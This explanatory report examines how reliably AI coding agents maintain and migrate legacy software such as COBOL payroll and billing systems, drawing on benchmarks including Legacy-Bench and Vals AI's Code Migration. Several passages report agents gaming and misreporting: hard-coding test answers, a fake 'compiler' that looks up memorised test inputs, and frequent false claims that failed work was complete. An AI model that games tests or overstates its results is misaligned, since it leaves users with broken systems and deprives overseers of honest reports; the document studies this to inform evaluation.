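# AI agents maintaining legacy enterprise software: what the evidence shows about their reliability

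## Old enterprise systems and how an agent's reliability on them is measured

A legacy system is old software that an organisation still depends on, with poor documentation, few tests and nobody left who fully knows what it does. Banks keep accounts on such systems, and governments, insurers and manufacturers use them for payroll, benefits, policies and stock. Companies have begun to hand the upkeep of this software to AI coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands without a person directing each step. The work includes maintenance, which means fixing, extending and updating a system while keeping the behaviour its users rely on, and migration, which means moving a program to another language, language version or framework without changing what it does. Both require the agent to preserve most of the program's behaviour, which can be hard to determine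 in an old system.

### What makes a system legacy

Much of this software is written in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. *Spec2COBOLRot* (Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher, 2026) describes how COBOL systems decay. Over decades, programmers add patches, features and emergency fixes, often without updating the documentation, and then retire, leaving the code as the only complete statement of the business rules.

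The IT company Sopra Steria gave the three researchers 14 payroll programs from a real application. They are batch jobs, programs that work through whole files of records with no user at a screen, and together they run from sorting the input files to producing payslips. The median program has 4,660 lines and the longest 28,387. The longest also contains 1,678 GOTO statements, each of which makes execution jump to another place in the program, so nobody can read it from top to bottom. The programs make heavy use of "copybooks", common files that fix the layout of a record field by field. If one program starts writing an amount one character wider, every program that reads the file afterwards will pick up the wrong characters, quite possibly without an error. (COBOL's number formats set traps of their own.)

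Legacy systems need not be very old. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) worked on a system for running shopping malls, written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The system has more than 200 clients, and its core alone has 819,000 lines of code. Many of its business rules are written into the code for its screens. Alves, who maintains the system professionally, had to go through the source by hand to establish what twelve of its features did, and counted 160 rules and 171 database operations.

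The best-known definition of legacy code is based on tests rather than age. "To me, legacy code is simply code without tests," the programmer Michael Feathers wrote in a book quoted by the blog post *Legacy code with really good tests is still legacy code*. An earlier paper with the same title as the book, *Working Effectively With Legacy Code* (Feathers, 2002), had already argued that people are writing legacy code right now. A programmer with tests learns at once when a change has broken something, but without them "you just don't know whether things are getting better or worse." The blog post's title objects to this definition, and the objection has some merit, since a system can have good tests and still run on a dead platform, with nobody around who knows why its rules are what they are. For coding agents, though, the missing tests are probably the biggest part of the trouble, because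 of how agents work.

### How a coding agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, sends the model the user's request with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the output to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model replies with a message and no tool request, and control returns to the user.

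An agent asked to change a billing program might read the billing routine, edit it, compile it, get an error, edit it again, run the tests, see two of them fail, and continue from there. The error and the failed tests become part of the model's next input, which lets it correct its work. The loop itself doesn't check that the work is right. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its agent Claude Code, says that Claude "stops when the work looks done". The guide advises users to supply a check that the agent can run, such as a test suite or a script that compares output with a stored sample, because otherwise they have to notice every mistake themselves.

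A wrong amount on a bill produces no error message, so the agent gets no sign of the mistake unless a test checks the amount. Such errors are easier to detect in the popular open-source projects from which SWE-bench and many other benchmarks take their tasks. These projects are clean repositories, meaning code collections with a working build, good tests, a version history and clear task descriptions. Legacy systems usually lack several of these.

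### Three properties, in one billing program

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company's old billing program drops fractions of a cent, and nobody wrote that down. The company asks an agent to add a 2% late fee to overdue bills. The only test checks that an overdue bill of $100.00 comes to $102.00.

Suppose the agent codes the fee correctly but also replaces the old arithmetic with a standard rounding routine because it looks tidier. The test passes, but an overdue bill of $49.75 now comes to $50.75, where the old convention would have given $50.74, and some ordinary bills also go up by a cent. This is called silent breakage, which means wrong behaviour that raises no error and fails no test that the agent or its reviewers run.

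Now suppose instead that the agent misreads the due date and cannot get the fee to work. After several failures it adds a line that returns $102.00 whenever the bill is $100.00. The test passes, and no other late customer ever pays a fee. This is reward hacking on tests, which means making tests pass by a route that defeats their purpose. Deleting the test would be another such route. (The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model in training earns a score, the reward, and sometimes finds a way to earn it without doing the task.)

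The company gets the same report in both cases, showing that one test passed. A second test, on the $49.75 bill, would expose either fault. But if the agents could see that test too, the honest one would correct its rounding, while the other might just add a second special case.

An agent has long-horizon reliability if the whole system, including earlier features, is still correct after the agent has made many changes. Suppose the agent adds the late fee correctly, and over the next year the company asks for payment plans, a new tax rate and a discount for pensioners. While adding payment plans, the agent changes how the program stores due dates, and the late fee stops working. Programmers call this a regression, a change that breaks something that worked before. Anyone who runs the old late-fee test can detect it, because the test will fail.

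Agents have had trouble keeping software working through successive changes, even in ordinary repositories. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave models chains of requests and tracked the 12,401 tests that began to fail along the way. Depending on the model, only 14–33% of those tests ever passed again, and the repairs came within a request or two. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), agents built on their own earlier work through three successive changes, and at most 24% of these runs stayed fully correct throughout. That would mean a success rate of about 62% per change if the changes were independent, but they are not, because faults carry over from one change to the next. Where the earlier tests still passed, agent-written code was as good a starting point as the human developers' code. The test conditions were also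 harsh because the agents could not see the tests from earlier tasks. Companies that have such tests can let their agents run them, but those with legacy systems often have none.

### Who decides what is correct

A second test for the $49.75 bill has to contain the right answer, $50.74, and somebody has to know it. The part of a test that judges the result is its oracle, and *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) states that "A test is only as good as its oracle." The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct output from incorrect output. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues sort oracles by their source. A tester may have a formal specification or, without one, may derive the answer from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Some faults, such as crashes, can be recognized without a specification because they are wrong in almost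 any program. When all of these are inadequate, a person has to judge the output.

A legacy system has no usable specification, and the people who could have judged its output have often left, so the old program is the only remaining reference for correct output. Feathers recommended that, before changing anything, the programmer write a "test covering", a set of tests that records what the code does now. The current behaviour counts as correct for the time being, and if any recorded results turn out to be wrong, the programmer deals with them later as a separate job.

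This preserves bugs, which is sometimes the right thing to do. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, which it was not, because it copied the error from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, so that users could move files between the two. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, correcting the error is technically possible but would shift almost all dates in existing worksheets by a day. Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, use the term "broken-as-usual" for behaviour that never met the original product definition but has become part of the product. The missing fraction of a cent in the billing program may be a bug or a policy. Nobody can tell which from the code alone, so an agent that "fixes" it is making a decision that belongs to the company.

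Taking the current code as the standard causes problems when somebody wants to fix a fault in it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) planted faults in 145 past code changes from three open-source projects, kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a language model write new tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the new tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. Part of the imbalance comes from the procedure, in which the model kept revising each test until it passed on the code it was given, but common test-writing tools do the same. On a legacy system, a test that enforces a fault is what Feathers asked for, but it will fail when somebody corrects the fault.

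Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that if an agent writes both the code and the tests and misreads the request, both will share the misreading, so the tests won't catch it. For example, an agent that took "2% late fee" to mean 2% for every month of delay would write tests for that, and they would pass. Even an agent that reads the request correctly tests only what it thought of. In their small study with 46 planted faults, a verifying agent starting from a fresh context caught more faults than the building agent's own tests did. Using a model from a different provider as the verifier did not improve the result further.

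An agent's own passing tests can be weak evidence that its code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which features evolve over several stages, agents whose final self-tests passed then passed the benchmark's tests of the new behaviour at a mean rate of 52.9% on comparable runs, against 47.9% for agents whose final self-tests failed. After a stage that had gone wrong, agents failed to notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. This may be partly because they check the wrong thing. In 75.3% of the failed runs in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or had tested a stand-in, such as an internal routine that the live system did not use.

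Agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that an agent's fix is correct. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which tested GPT-5, Llama 4 and other models, found that one model produced nearly identical wrong fixes for a task across runs because it misread the task the same way each time.

### The basic measures

Benchmarks get round the agent's own tests by scoring with hidden tests, which the agent can neither see nor edit. Comparing visible and hidden results gives a simple measure of how far a green report flatters the code:

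gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests tried each feature alone, and the hidden ones combined features, as real use would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap at the 90th percentile, close to the worst cases, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though the data were widely scattered.

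Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that term is too broad to capture the distinction in the billing example. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. Other failures came from features that worked separately but did not share data properly, which may just be unfinished work. A hidden test catches both kinds of fault, but somebody has to read the code or the record of the agent's actions to tell them apart.

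Test coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches (the possible outcomes of each decision in the code) that the tests run. Low coverage means that some code went unchecked, but even high coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch errors. For example, the single $100.00 test may run every line of the late-fee calculation and still miss the rounding error.

For migrations, the natural measure is parity, which is agreement between the outputs of the old program and its replacement on the same inputs. This treats the old program's behavior as correct, including its bugs. The definition of output varies. Alves and colleagues, for example, checked whether the old and new versions stored the same values in the same database tables, and separately whether the new code contained the same business rules. Their agent averaged 70% equivalence, ranging from 92% on simple features to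 47% on complex ones. Parity is established only for the inputs tested, so a parity figure should be reported with test coverage.

Finally, "pass rate" can mean either the share of tests passed or the share of programs fully reproduced, meaning that the migrated version passes every hidden test. Suppose an agent migrates ten programs, each with 20 hidden tests, and fails ten tests in all, so it passes 95% of the tests. Its rate of full reproduction is 90% if all ten failures are in one program, but zero if each program has one failure.

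## Legacy-Bench: wrong results that look right

Most benchmarks for coding agents use modern languages such as Python and JavaScript. On April 1, 2026, Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, published *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), which tests agents on older languages. Of its hundreds of tasks, 46% are in COBOL, 32% in Java 7 (released in 2011), 6% in BASIC, and about 5% each in C89 (the 1989 standard of C), Fortran and assembly. The best agent solved 42.5% of the tasks. When agents failed, they nearly always submitted the work as finished.

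### The tasks and the scores

Each task comes with a written instruction and a container, a sealed computing environment that holds the source files and data. Some tasks require a bug fix, others new functionality or a migration. The agent can compile and run the program in the container while it works. When it stops, hidden tests determine whether it succeeded.

One COBOL task involves calculating what railway companies owe each other for using freight cars. The agent has to debug four modules and write a fifth, read records in a mainframe character encoding, and apply the industry's rules on which railway is responsible for a car at each of 24 hourly positions. It then has to produce three files whose records are exactly 52 or 44 bytes long.

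Factory tested 12 combinations of model and scaffold. The scores on its results page, *Legacy Bench*, are shares of tasks solved, so an agent that passes most but not all of a task's tests fails the task.

| Model | Share of tasks solved with Droid | Share of tasks solved with another agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.5% | 39.4% (Codex CLI) |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.7% | 40.1% (Codex CLI) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.7% | 36.0% (Gemini CLI) |
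| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 33.0% (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5 | 32.2% | – |
| Composer 2 | – | 31.0% (Cursor) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.2% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.9% | – |

Droid beat the model maker's own agent in all four direct comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Part of the gap came from avoidable failures in Gemini CLI. It failed at least two tasks because of a bug that made it reject valid shell commands, and on three others it reported success without compiling and testing the code, which Droid requires. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold. According to Tchourakov and colleagues, the same frontier models score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses clean repositories.

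COBOL was the hardest of the large groups. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved 54.2% of the Java 7 tasks. On COBOL, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 34.8%, the highest score of any model, and Opus solved 18.1%. Weighted by COBOL's share of the benchmark, that gap accounts for 7.7 of the 7.9 points between their overall scores. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL.

Some results were odd in the languages with fewer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81% of the BASIC tasks. GLM-5 tied for the best score on Fortran migrations, with 67%, but fixed none of the assembly bugs. These figures are probably based on very few tasks. If the benchmark has 400 tasks, for instance, a language that makes up 5% of it has only 20, so each task changes a model's score in that language by five points. Fortran migrations are only some of the Fortran tasks, so each one affects the migration score even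 more.

Agents solved bug-fixing tasks about twice as often as tasks that required new functionality, and solved those about twice as often as migrations. Tchourakov and colleagues conclude that a migration's difficulty depends on the target language rather than the source, because agents moved Fortran programs to C++ fairly well and could check their work in a language they handle well. But the source language must matter too, because agents rarely succeeded in moving COBOL programs to C++, Java or Rust. A likely reason, which Tchourakov and colleagues give in an appendix, is that COBOL's decimal arithmetic has no direct equivalent in most modern languages.

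### How COBOL loses a digit

On the bug-fixing tasks, agents did best in Java 7 and worst in COBOL. Tchourakov and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent sees after a failed attempt. A Java program that hits an error typically stops and prints a stack trace, which lists the routines that were running, with line numbers. The agent goes to the line, changes it and runs the program again. If the change was wrong, the agent gets another trace, and each failure narrows the search. A COBOL program with an incorrect amount in it compiles, runs to the end and writes a file of plausible numbers, so the agent reads the file, sees nothing wrong and stops.

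COBOL's number formats make such errors easy to commit. A program declares each number field with a pattern that fixes how many digits it holds and where the decimal point goes. Mainframe programs often store these fields as packed decimal. As IBM's *Formats for numeric data* explains, this format puts two digits in each byte, except that the last byte holds one digit and the sign. In signed fields the sign is a C for plus or a D for minus, according to Broadcom. The number +12345 therefore takes up three bytes:

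12 34 5C

The bytes contain no decimal point, because the program's declaration supplies it. A program that declares five whole digits reads these bytes as 12,345, and one that declares two decimal places reads them as 123.45, both without an error.

When a program copies a number into a smaller field, COBOL's MOVE statement lines up the decimal points and drops any digits that don't fit at either end (Royce, *COBOL*, 1991). For example, a field with four digits before the decimal point stores $1,234.56 as 01 23 45 6C. After a MOVE into a field with three digits before the point, the bytes are 23 45 6C, or $234.56, which is still a valid amount. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, has a rule against such statements and gives the example of 178.7 becoming 78.7.

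Arithmetic statements can carry a SIZE ERROR clause that catches a result too big for its field, but MOVE cannot, according to ManualsOnline's *Handling Numeric Data*, which comes from a Compaq COBOL manual. To catch the loss, a programmer has to write a separate test or copy the value with an arithmetic statement. Otherwise, the program continues with the smaller number.

Suppose three employees earned $812.40, $945.10 and $1,234.56 this week, but an agent has given the payroll program a pay field with only three digits before the decimal point. The third payslip shows $234.56. A 20% tax on it comes to $46.91 instead of $246.91, and the department's total pay is $1,992.06 instead of $2,992.06. Adding up the payslips also gives $1,992.06, so that check wouldn't reveal the error. A test that used only the first two employees would also pass.

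A payroll task in Legacy-Bench went wrong in a similar way. The agent's program calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125, which made every total that depended on it wrong, but 24 of the 29 tests still passed. The agent couldn't see the cause here either, though it can't have been a lost leading digit, since that would have made the amount smaller.

An experiment with older models supports the explanation. In *COBOLAssist*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models write COBOL programs for 146 tasks and revise them using the compiler's error messages. With GPT-4o, the share of programs that compiled rose from 41.8% to 95.9%, while the share that worked correctly rose only from 16.4% to 29.5%. After the revisions, more than two-thirds of the programs that compiled were still wrong.

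The same problem occurs outside COBOL. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 business tasks in Odoo, which companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. Coding mistakes, such as a wrong field name, raised errors, but mistakes about the business mostly didn't. One agent, told to order only from American vendors, ignored the country field and chose vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, and Odoo accepted this. The agents almost always reported success, regardless of the quality of their work.

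Still, silent errors are probably only part of why COBOL scores are so low. The COBOL tasks differ from the Java ones and may be harder, and models have seen far less COBOL in training. Java programs can also fail silently. Tchourakov and colleagues describe a telephone billing program in Java 7 that corrupts records without any error because it assumes the wrong byte order. To isolate the effect of silent errors, somebody would have to plant the same faults in equivalent programs and vary only whether the agent gets an error message.

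### Mainframes that agents cannot use

The agents in Legacy-Bench could run their COBOL because the containers include GnuCOBOL, a compiler for ordinary computers. But production COBOL mostly runs on mainframes, together with job schedulers, transaction software, databases and file systems that an agent's Linux machine doesn't have. Programmers usually access these systems through restricted terminals, where they submit a job and wait for its output.

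Cognition's *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026) treats this as the most serious obstacle. Cognition sells Devin, a competitor of Droid, so it has a reason to stress other agents' failures, but its example is plausible. Itaú Unibanco, a Brazilian bank, tried several agents on its COBOL programs. The agents wrote lines that ran past column 72, where COBOL code has to end, and mishandled a type of number field. The code broke on the mainframe, and engineers ended up watching every session and correcting the errors by hand.

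If an agent can't access the mainframe, a company can still have it migrate a batch job by recording the job's input and output files there and giving them to the agent. The agent rewrites the job in a modern language on its own machine and revises it until its output matches the recorded output. Cognition estimates that batch jobs make up 30–50% of COBOL migrations. Programs that serve users live are harder to migrate because their behavior depends on a database that has been changing for decades, and there are no neat pairs of input and output to test against. In April 2026, Cognition considered agents unable to migrate these programs on their own.

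Even code that runs on both a test machine and a mainframe can give different answers on each. An option in IBM's compiler controls what happens when a value is too big for a binary number field. In an example from IBM, a program moves 123451 into a two-digit field. The default setting leaves 51 in the field, and another setting leaves −7621. An agent's code can pass its tests on a machine that uses one setting and still give wrong results on a mainframe that uses the other.

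### What the failed work looked like

Tchourakov and colleagues found five recurring kinds of failure, which they rank by frequency without giving counts. The most common was a small logic error in code that was otherwise nearly right, as in the payroll case. Almost as often, the agent handled the usual inputs but not the rest. One program had to decode seven special character codes from web pages but handled only five, and another could encode plain English text but not accented letters or other extended characters.

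The next most common failure was output in the wrong format. The calculation was right, but the program wrote a whole number where the next system expected a fixed number of decimals, or "0" instead of "Q0" for a processor register. Less often, the output was off by a single byte, such as a missing line break at the end of a file. In the rarest failures, the agent misread the specification, including the rules on who is responsible for a freight car, and wrote code that was internally consistent but did the wrong thing.

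It is reasonable to fail a program over a missing line break, because old systems exchange data in fixed positions and a format error can do as much damage as a wrong calculation. The bigger difference for a company is how soon it would find the error. If the next program rejects a malformed file, staff find out that night. The two most common kinds of failure on the list, wrong deductions and unhandled characters, can go unnoticed until a customer or an auditor spots them.

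None of the five involves reward hacking. The agents could not see the tests used to score their work, and as far as the published account shows, they were trying to do the job correctly and made mistakes.

### What the 97% means

Tchourakov and colleagues write that in 97% of failures, "the agent believes it has solved the task." They don't explain how they determined what an agent believed, but presumably they went by its final message. Saying the work is done is close to the default in such a message, and nobody asked the agents how sure they were.

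The 97% figure also covers only failures. To judge how far to trust an agent's report of success, a manager also needs to know how often the agent reports success when it is right, but that number would make little difference here. Suppose the best combination attempts 1,000 tasks, solving 425 and failing 575. If the 97% applies to it, it reports success on about 558 of the failures. Even if it also reports success on every task it solved, only 425 of its 983 reports of success are true, or 43.2%. Without the report, the manager could already have put the chance at 42.5%. If the agent expressed doubt about some of its correct solutions, the share of true reports would be even lower.

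The 97% figure does not measure calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that thinks its fix has a 55% chance of being correct may still submit it as finished. For *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected probability estimates from agents. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing code that often span several files. A second agent on the same model then read each fix, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was correct. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the fixes were correct. The average estimate was 77% with Gemini 3 Pro, with 22% correct, and 61% with Claude Opus 4.5, with 27% correct.

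The estimates were also nearly as high for bad fixes as for good ones, so a company could not have used them to decide which fixes a person should review. Telling the second agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would drop the new field from the output, and gave it 25%. Across all three models, the share of failed fixes that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. With GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the estimates dropped by about the same amount for good and bad fixes, so the reviewer was no better at telling them apart.

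Newer models seem to admit problems more often. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on long software projects and counted the agents' reports on both passed and failed steps. The agents reported clean completion on 73% of the steps they passed. But 57% of the steps with a clean report had failed, only eight points below the 65% failure rate for all steps. These numbers imply that the agents gave a clean report on about half of their failed steps, well below 97%, though the two studies differ in their tasks and probably in what they counted as a report of success. Claude models were more likely than the others to admit gaps.

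Agents also make false reports outside benchmarks, often by exaggerating real work. Of the unfaithful claims collected in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% overstated the agent's success. In one database migration, the agent had to create the same indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. After two tests passed, it announced that all tasks were complete, but the code exited before creating the indexes for tables whose keys already had the new form.

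Asking the agent to check again does not guarantee a correct result either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to go through a piece of work item by item and confirm that the feature functioned. The agent replied that 10 of 10 tasks were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it immediately gave an error because the database lacked a required column.

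### How far the scores can be trusted

Factory designed and ran Legacy-Bench, and its own product, Droid, scored highest. Outsiders can check little of this, because the public release, Harbor's *legacy-bench*, has only ten tasks, four in COBOL and none in BASIC. Keeping the rest private has the advantage that models can't have memorised the answers. The comparison between Droid and its competitors deserves the most suspicion, and the margins are small. The finding that agents do badly on COBOL is easier to believe, since Droid did badly too.

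How closely the tasks resemble real maintenance is less clear. Tchourakov and colleagues acknowledge that they only approximated the mainframe services for submitting jobs, processing transactions and querying databases, and left out several old languages, including RPG and PL/I. They don't say how long the programs are or where they came from. Espinasse and colleagues point out that realistic COBOL is rarely public, and most of the payroll programs they studied ran to thousands of lines. The tasks also come with a specification, which the owner of a legacy system often can't provide. Real work is probably harder than the benchmark in these respects.

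Other features of the set-up make agents look worse than they might in practice. Each agent got one attempt per task. A company could allow several, though it would need a way to pick the right one. It could also supply better checks. Luan (2026) reports in *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*, a later work from Factory, that agents rebuilt complex programs to near-parity when they had to meet a completion standard they had written themselves.

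The scores are also old. Factory last updated its results page in April 2026, and it lists nothing newer than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models would very likely do better. On Vals AI's *Code Migration*, where a quarter of the programs are in COBOL, GPT-5.4 passed 35% of the hidden tests and the best model of October 2026 passed 70%. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, from the same month, also reports gains in COBOL.

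## COBOL migration scored by hidden tests

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 97.9% of COBOL migrations. The testing company Vals AI gave the same model 65.12% on a migration benchmark where a quarter of the programs are in COBOL. Both used hidden tests, and OpenAI's scoring rule was stricter. Most of the gap comes from the non-COBOL programs in Vals AI's benchmark.

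### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published two evaluations on October 19, and their figures are easy to mix up. In the first, MultiLangBench, the model builds a database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages. The engine has to be compatible with SQLite, a small database found in phones and browsers. In the second, the model rewrites an existing COBOL application in C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust.

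*ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (Miranda, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9% on the migration evaluation when it could reason at length and 86.6% with low reasoning effort. The hidden tests compared the observable output of the old and new programs byte by byte, and a single failed test made the whole migration a failure. Both scores are therefore the percentage of migrations that passed every test.

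At a 97.9% success rate, about one migration in 48 fails. Failures add up in old systems, which tend to be chains of programs that read each other's files. Suppose a company migrated the 14 payroll programs that Sopra Steria gave to researchers, and each had a 97.9% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all 14 would succeed is 74%. At the 86.6% rate, it is 13%.

Migrations of real payroll programs could easily score lower than that, depending on how the programs compare with OpenAI's. OpenAI also designed the evaluation, sells the model, and had trained its models to work in these languages, though none of this makes the result wrong. The scoring rule leaves little room for bias, because the programs either match or they don't, but there is more room for it in the choice of programs and test inputs.

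### Vals AI's forty programs

Vals AI's Code Migration v1 has 40 source programs. Thirty are open-source command-line tools written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++. The agent has to rewrite each tool in the other four languages, which makes 120 migrations. The remaining ten are COBOL systems that the agent has to rewrite in Java. Some are open-source, and Vals AI built others to resemble the systems companies run, with batch jobs, fixed file formats, terminal screens and data that carries over from one run to the next.

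The agent works offline with the original program and a set of instructions. When it submits its version, the grader builds it and runs the hidden tests, roughly 100 to 400 for each command-line tool. The score is the share of tests passed, averaged over the source programs. A migration that passes 80% of its tests gets 80% of the credit, but would get none under OpenAI's scoring.

On October 29, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest overall, at 69.83%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra at 67.74%. GPT-6.1 Sol came fifth but cost much less than the models above it, at $6.51 per task compared with $46.40 for Sonnet 5.5.

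The target language made little difference on the command-line tools. Average scores across all 79 models ranged only from 21.9% for migrations to Rust to 23.1% for migrations to Java. This is evidence against Tchourakov and colleagues' conclusion from Legacy-Bench that the target language decides how hard a migration is. It doesn't refute that conclusion, because all five target languages here are modern and some models do worse in a particular language. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, passed 76.6% of the tests in Java but 55.6% in Rust.

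### The COBOL scores inside the average

Vals AI's leaderboard has an overall score and a command-line score for each model, but no separate score for COBOL. Because all 40 source programs have equal weight, simple arithmetic recovers it:

overall = (30 × command-line score + 10 × COBOL score) ÷ 40

COBOL score = 4 × overall − 3 × command-line score

For GPT-6.1 Sol, this is 4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5, or 70.0%. Rounding in the published figures can shift the result by almost 0.2 points.

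| Model | Overall | Command-line tools | COBOL systems (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.2% | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1% | 63.5% | 70.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1% | 60.1% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9% | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 23.8% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% | 10.8% | 36.8% |
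| Kimi K3 | 16.1% | 1.5% | 59.9% |

Allowing for rounding, none of the 79 models in the last column scores above 70%, while 25 score exactly 70% and another seven score 60%. Since the ten systems have equal weight, the most likely explanation for this clustering is that a model usually passed either nearly all of a system's tests or none of them. The models at 70% would then have passed practically every test on seven systems and none on the other three.

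The failures on those three systems seem more likely to come from a fault in the tests or the grading than from the difficulty of the systems. The models range from small and cheap to the strongest on the market, and at least one would probably have passed a few tests if the tests and grading worked. Difficulty is still a possible explanation, because one mistake in a program's opening screen could fail every test that goes through that screen. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with Code Migration v1.1, which has revised test suites and a different scaffold, Pi, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

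If the benchmark was at fault, the highest possible COBOL score was 70%, which GPT-6.1 Sol achieved, and Vals AI's result would be fairly consistent with OpenAI's 97.9%. If the failures were real, even the best agents fail completely on three in ten COBOL systems.

The seven systems that the models reproduced were probably not very demanding. Kimi K3 scored 60% on COBOL even though it passed only 1.5% of the tests on the command-line tools. A bank can't learn much from these results about how the models would handle payroll programs like Sopra Steria's.

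Claude Fable 5 was among the better models on the command-line tools but scored only 40% on COBOL, apparently because it scored zero on three systems that much weaker models got right. A program scores zero on every test if it fails to build or if Vals AI's checker rejects it for cheating. Either could explain the zeros even if the model understood COBOL.

### A program that passes 95% of its tests

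On the command-line tools, where scores are less all-or-nothing, Vals AI also counted how many migrations passed a given share of their tests. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 of the 120 migrations and at least 65% on 78, but it fully reproduced none. Claude Fable 5 passed at least half on 73 migrations and at least 65% on 64, and it fully reproduced six. No other model in the analysis fully reproduced any.

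The analysis names only GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Vals AI seems to have written it before adding Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, since its text still ranks GPT-6 Astra first. The newer models may have reproduced some tools in full. But under OpenAI's rule, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 0% on these tools instead of 67.5%, and Fable 5 would have scored 5% instead of 60.1%.

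The more tests there are, the harder it is to pass them all. If failures were independent, a program would need a 99.65% chance of passing each test to have a 50% chance of passing all 200. The required rate is somewhat lower in practice because one fault often breaks several tests.

How serious it is to fail a few percent of the tests depends on what those tests cover. Suppose a savings bank has a program that works out one day's interest on each account every night and adds it to a running total. On the last night of each quarter, the program also pays that total into the account and resets the total to zero. An agent rewrites the program in Java but leaves out the reset. The bank then runs 200 tests that the agent never saw. The new program passes the 190 that cover ordinary nights, for a score of 95%, but fails all ten that cover the end of a quarter, because the output file still contains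 the old total instead of zero.

If the bank put the program into service based only on that percentage, nothing would go wrong for months. At the end of the first quarter, an account with $10,000 at 4% a year would receive about $100, the correct amount. At the end of the second quarter, it would receive about $200, because the total would still include the first quarter's interest. With 50,000 such accounts, the bank would overpay by about $5 million in one night, without an error message.

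Another program could also score 95% because it words one error message differently and ten tests check that message. The bank could probably use that program the same day. Neither the average pass rate nor full reproduction can distinguish the two programs, but full reproduction, which both fail, at least doesn't make the first one look nearly finished. A company choosing between agents would do better to ask for the list of failed tests.

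### Larger programs, lower scores

If the COBOL systems that nearly every model reproduced were small, high scores on them may not carry over to large ones. The best evidence on how size affects results comes from *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, February 2026), though it includes no COBOL. Its 21 open-source programs span eight languages and total 1.6 million lines of code, ranging from a 14-line demonstration to a 211,000-line calculator. The agent gets a program's complete source and an empty folder, and has to reproduce the program in another language.

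Li and colleagues wanted the same tests to work on both versions, so they chose only programs that tests could operate from outside, through typed commands or web requests. They converted each project's existing tests to that form and checked that the original passed all of them, which left 11,616 tests. They ran four combinations of scaffold and model on each program, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

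| Size of the original | Programs | Average share of tests passed | Runs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
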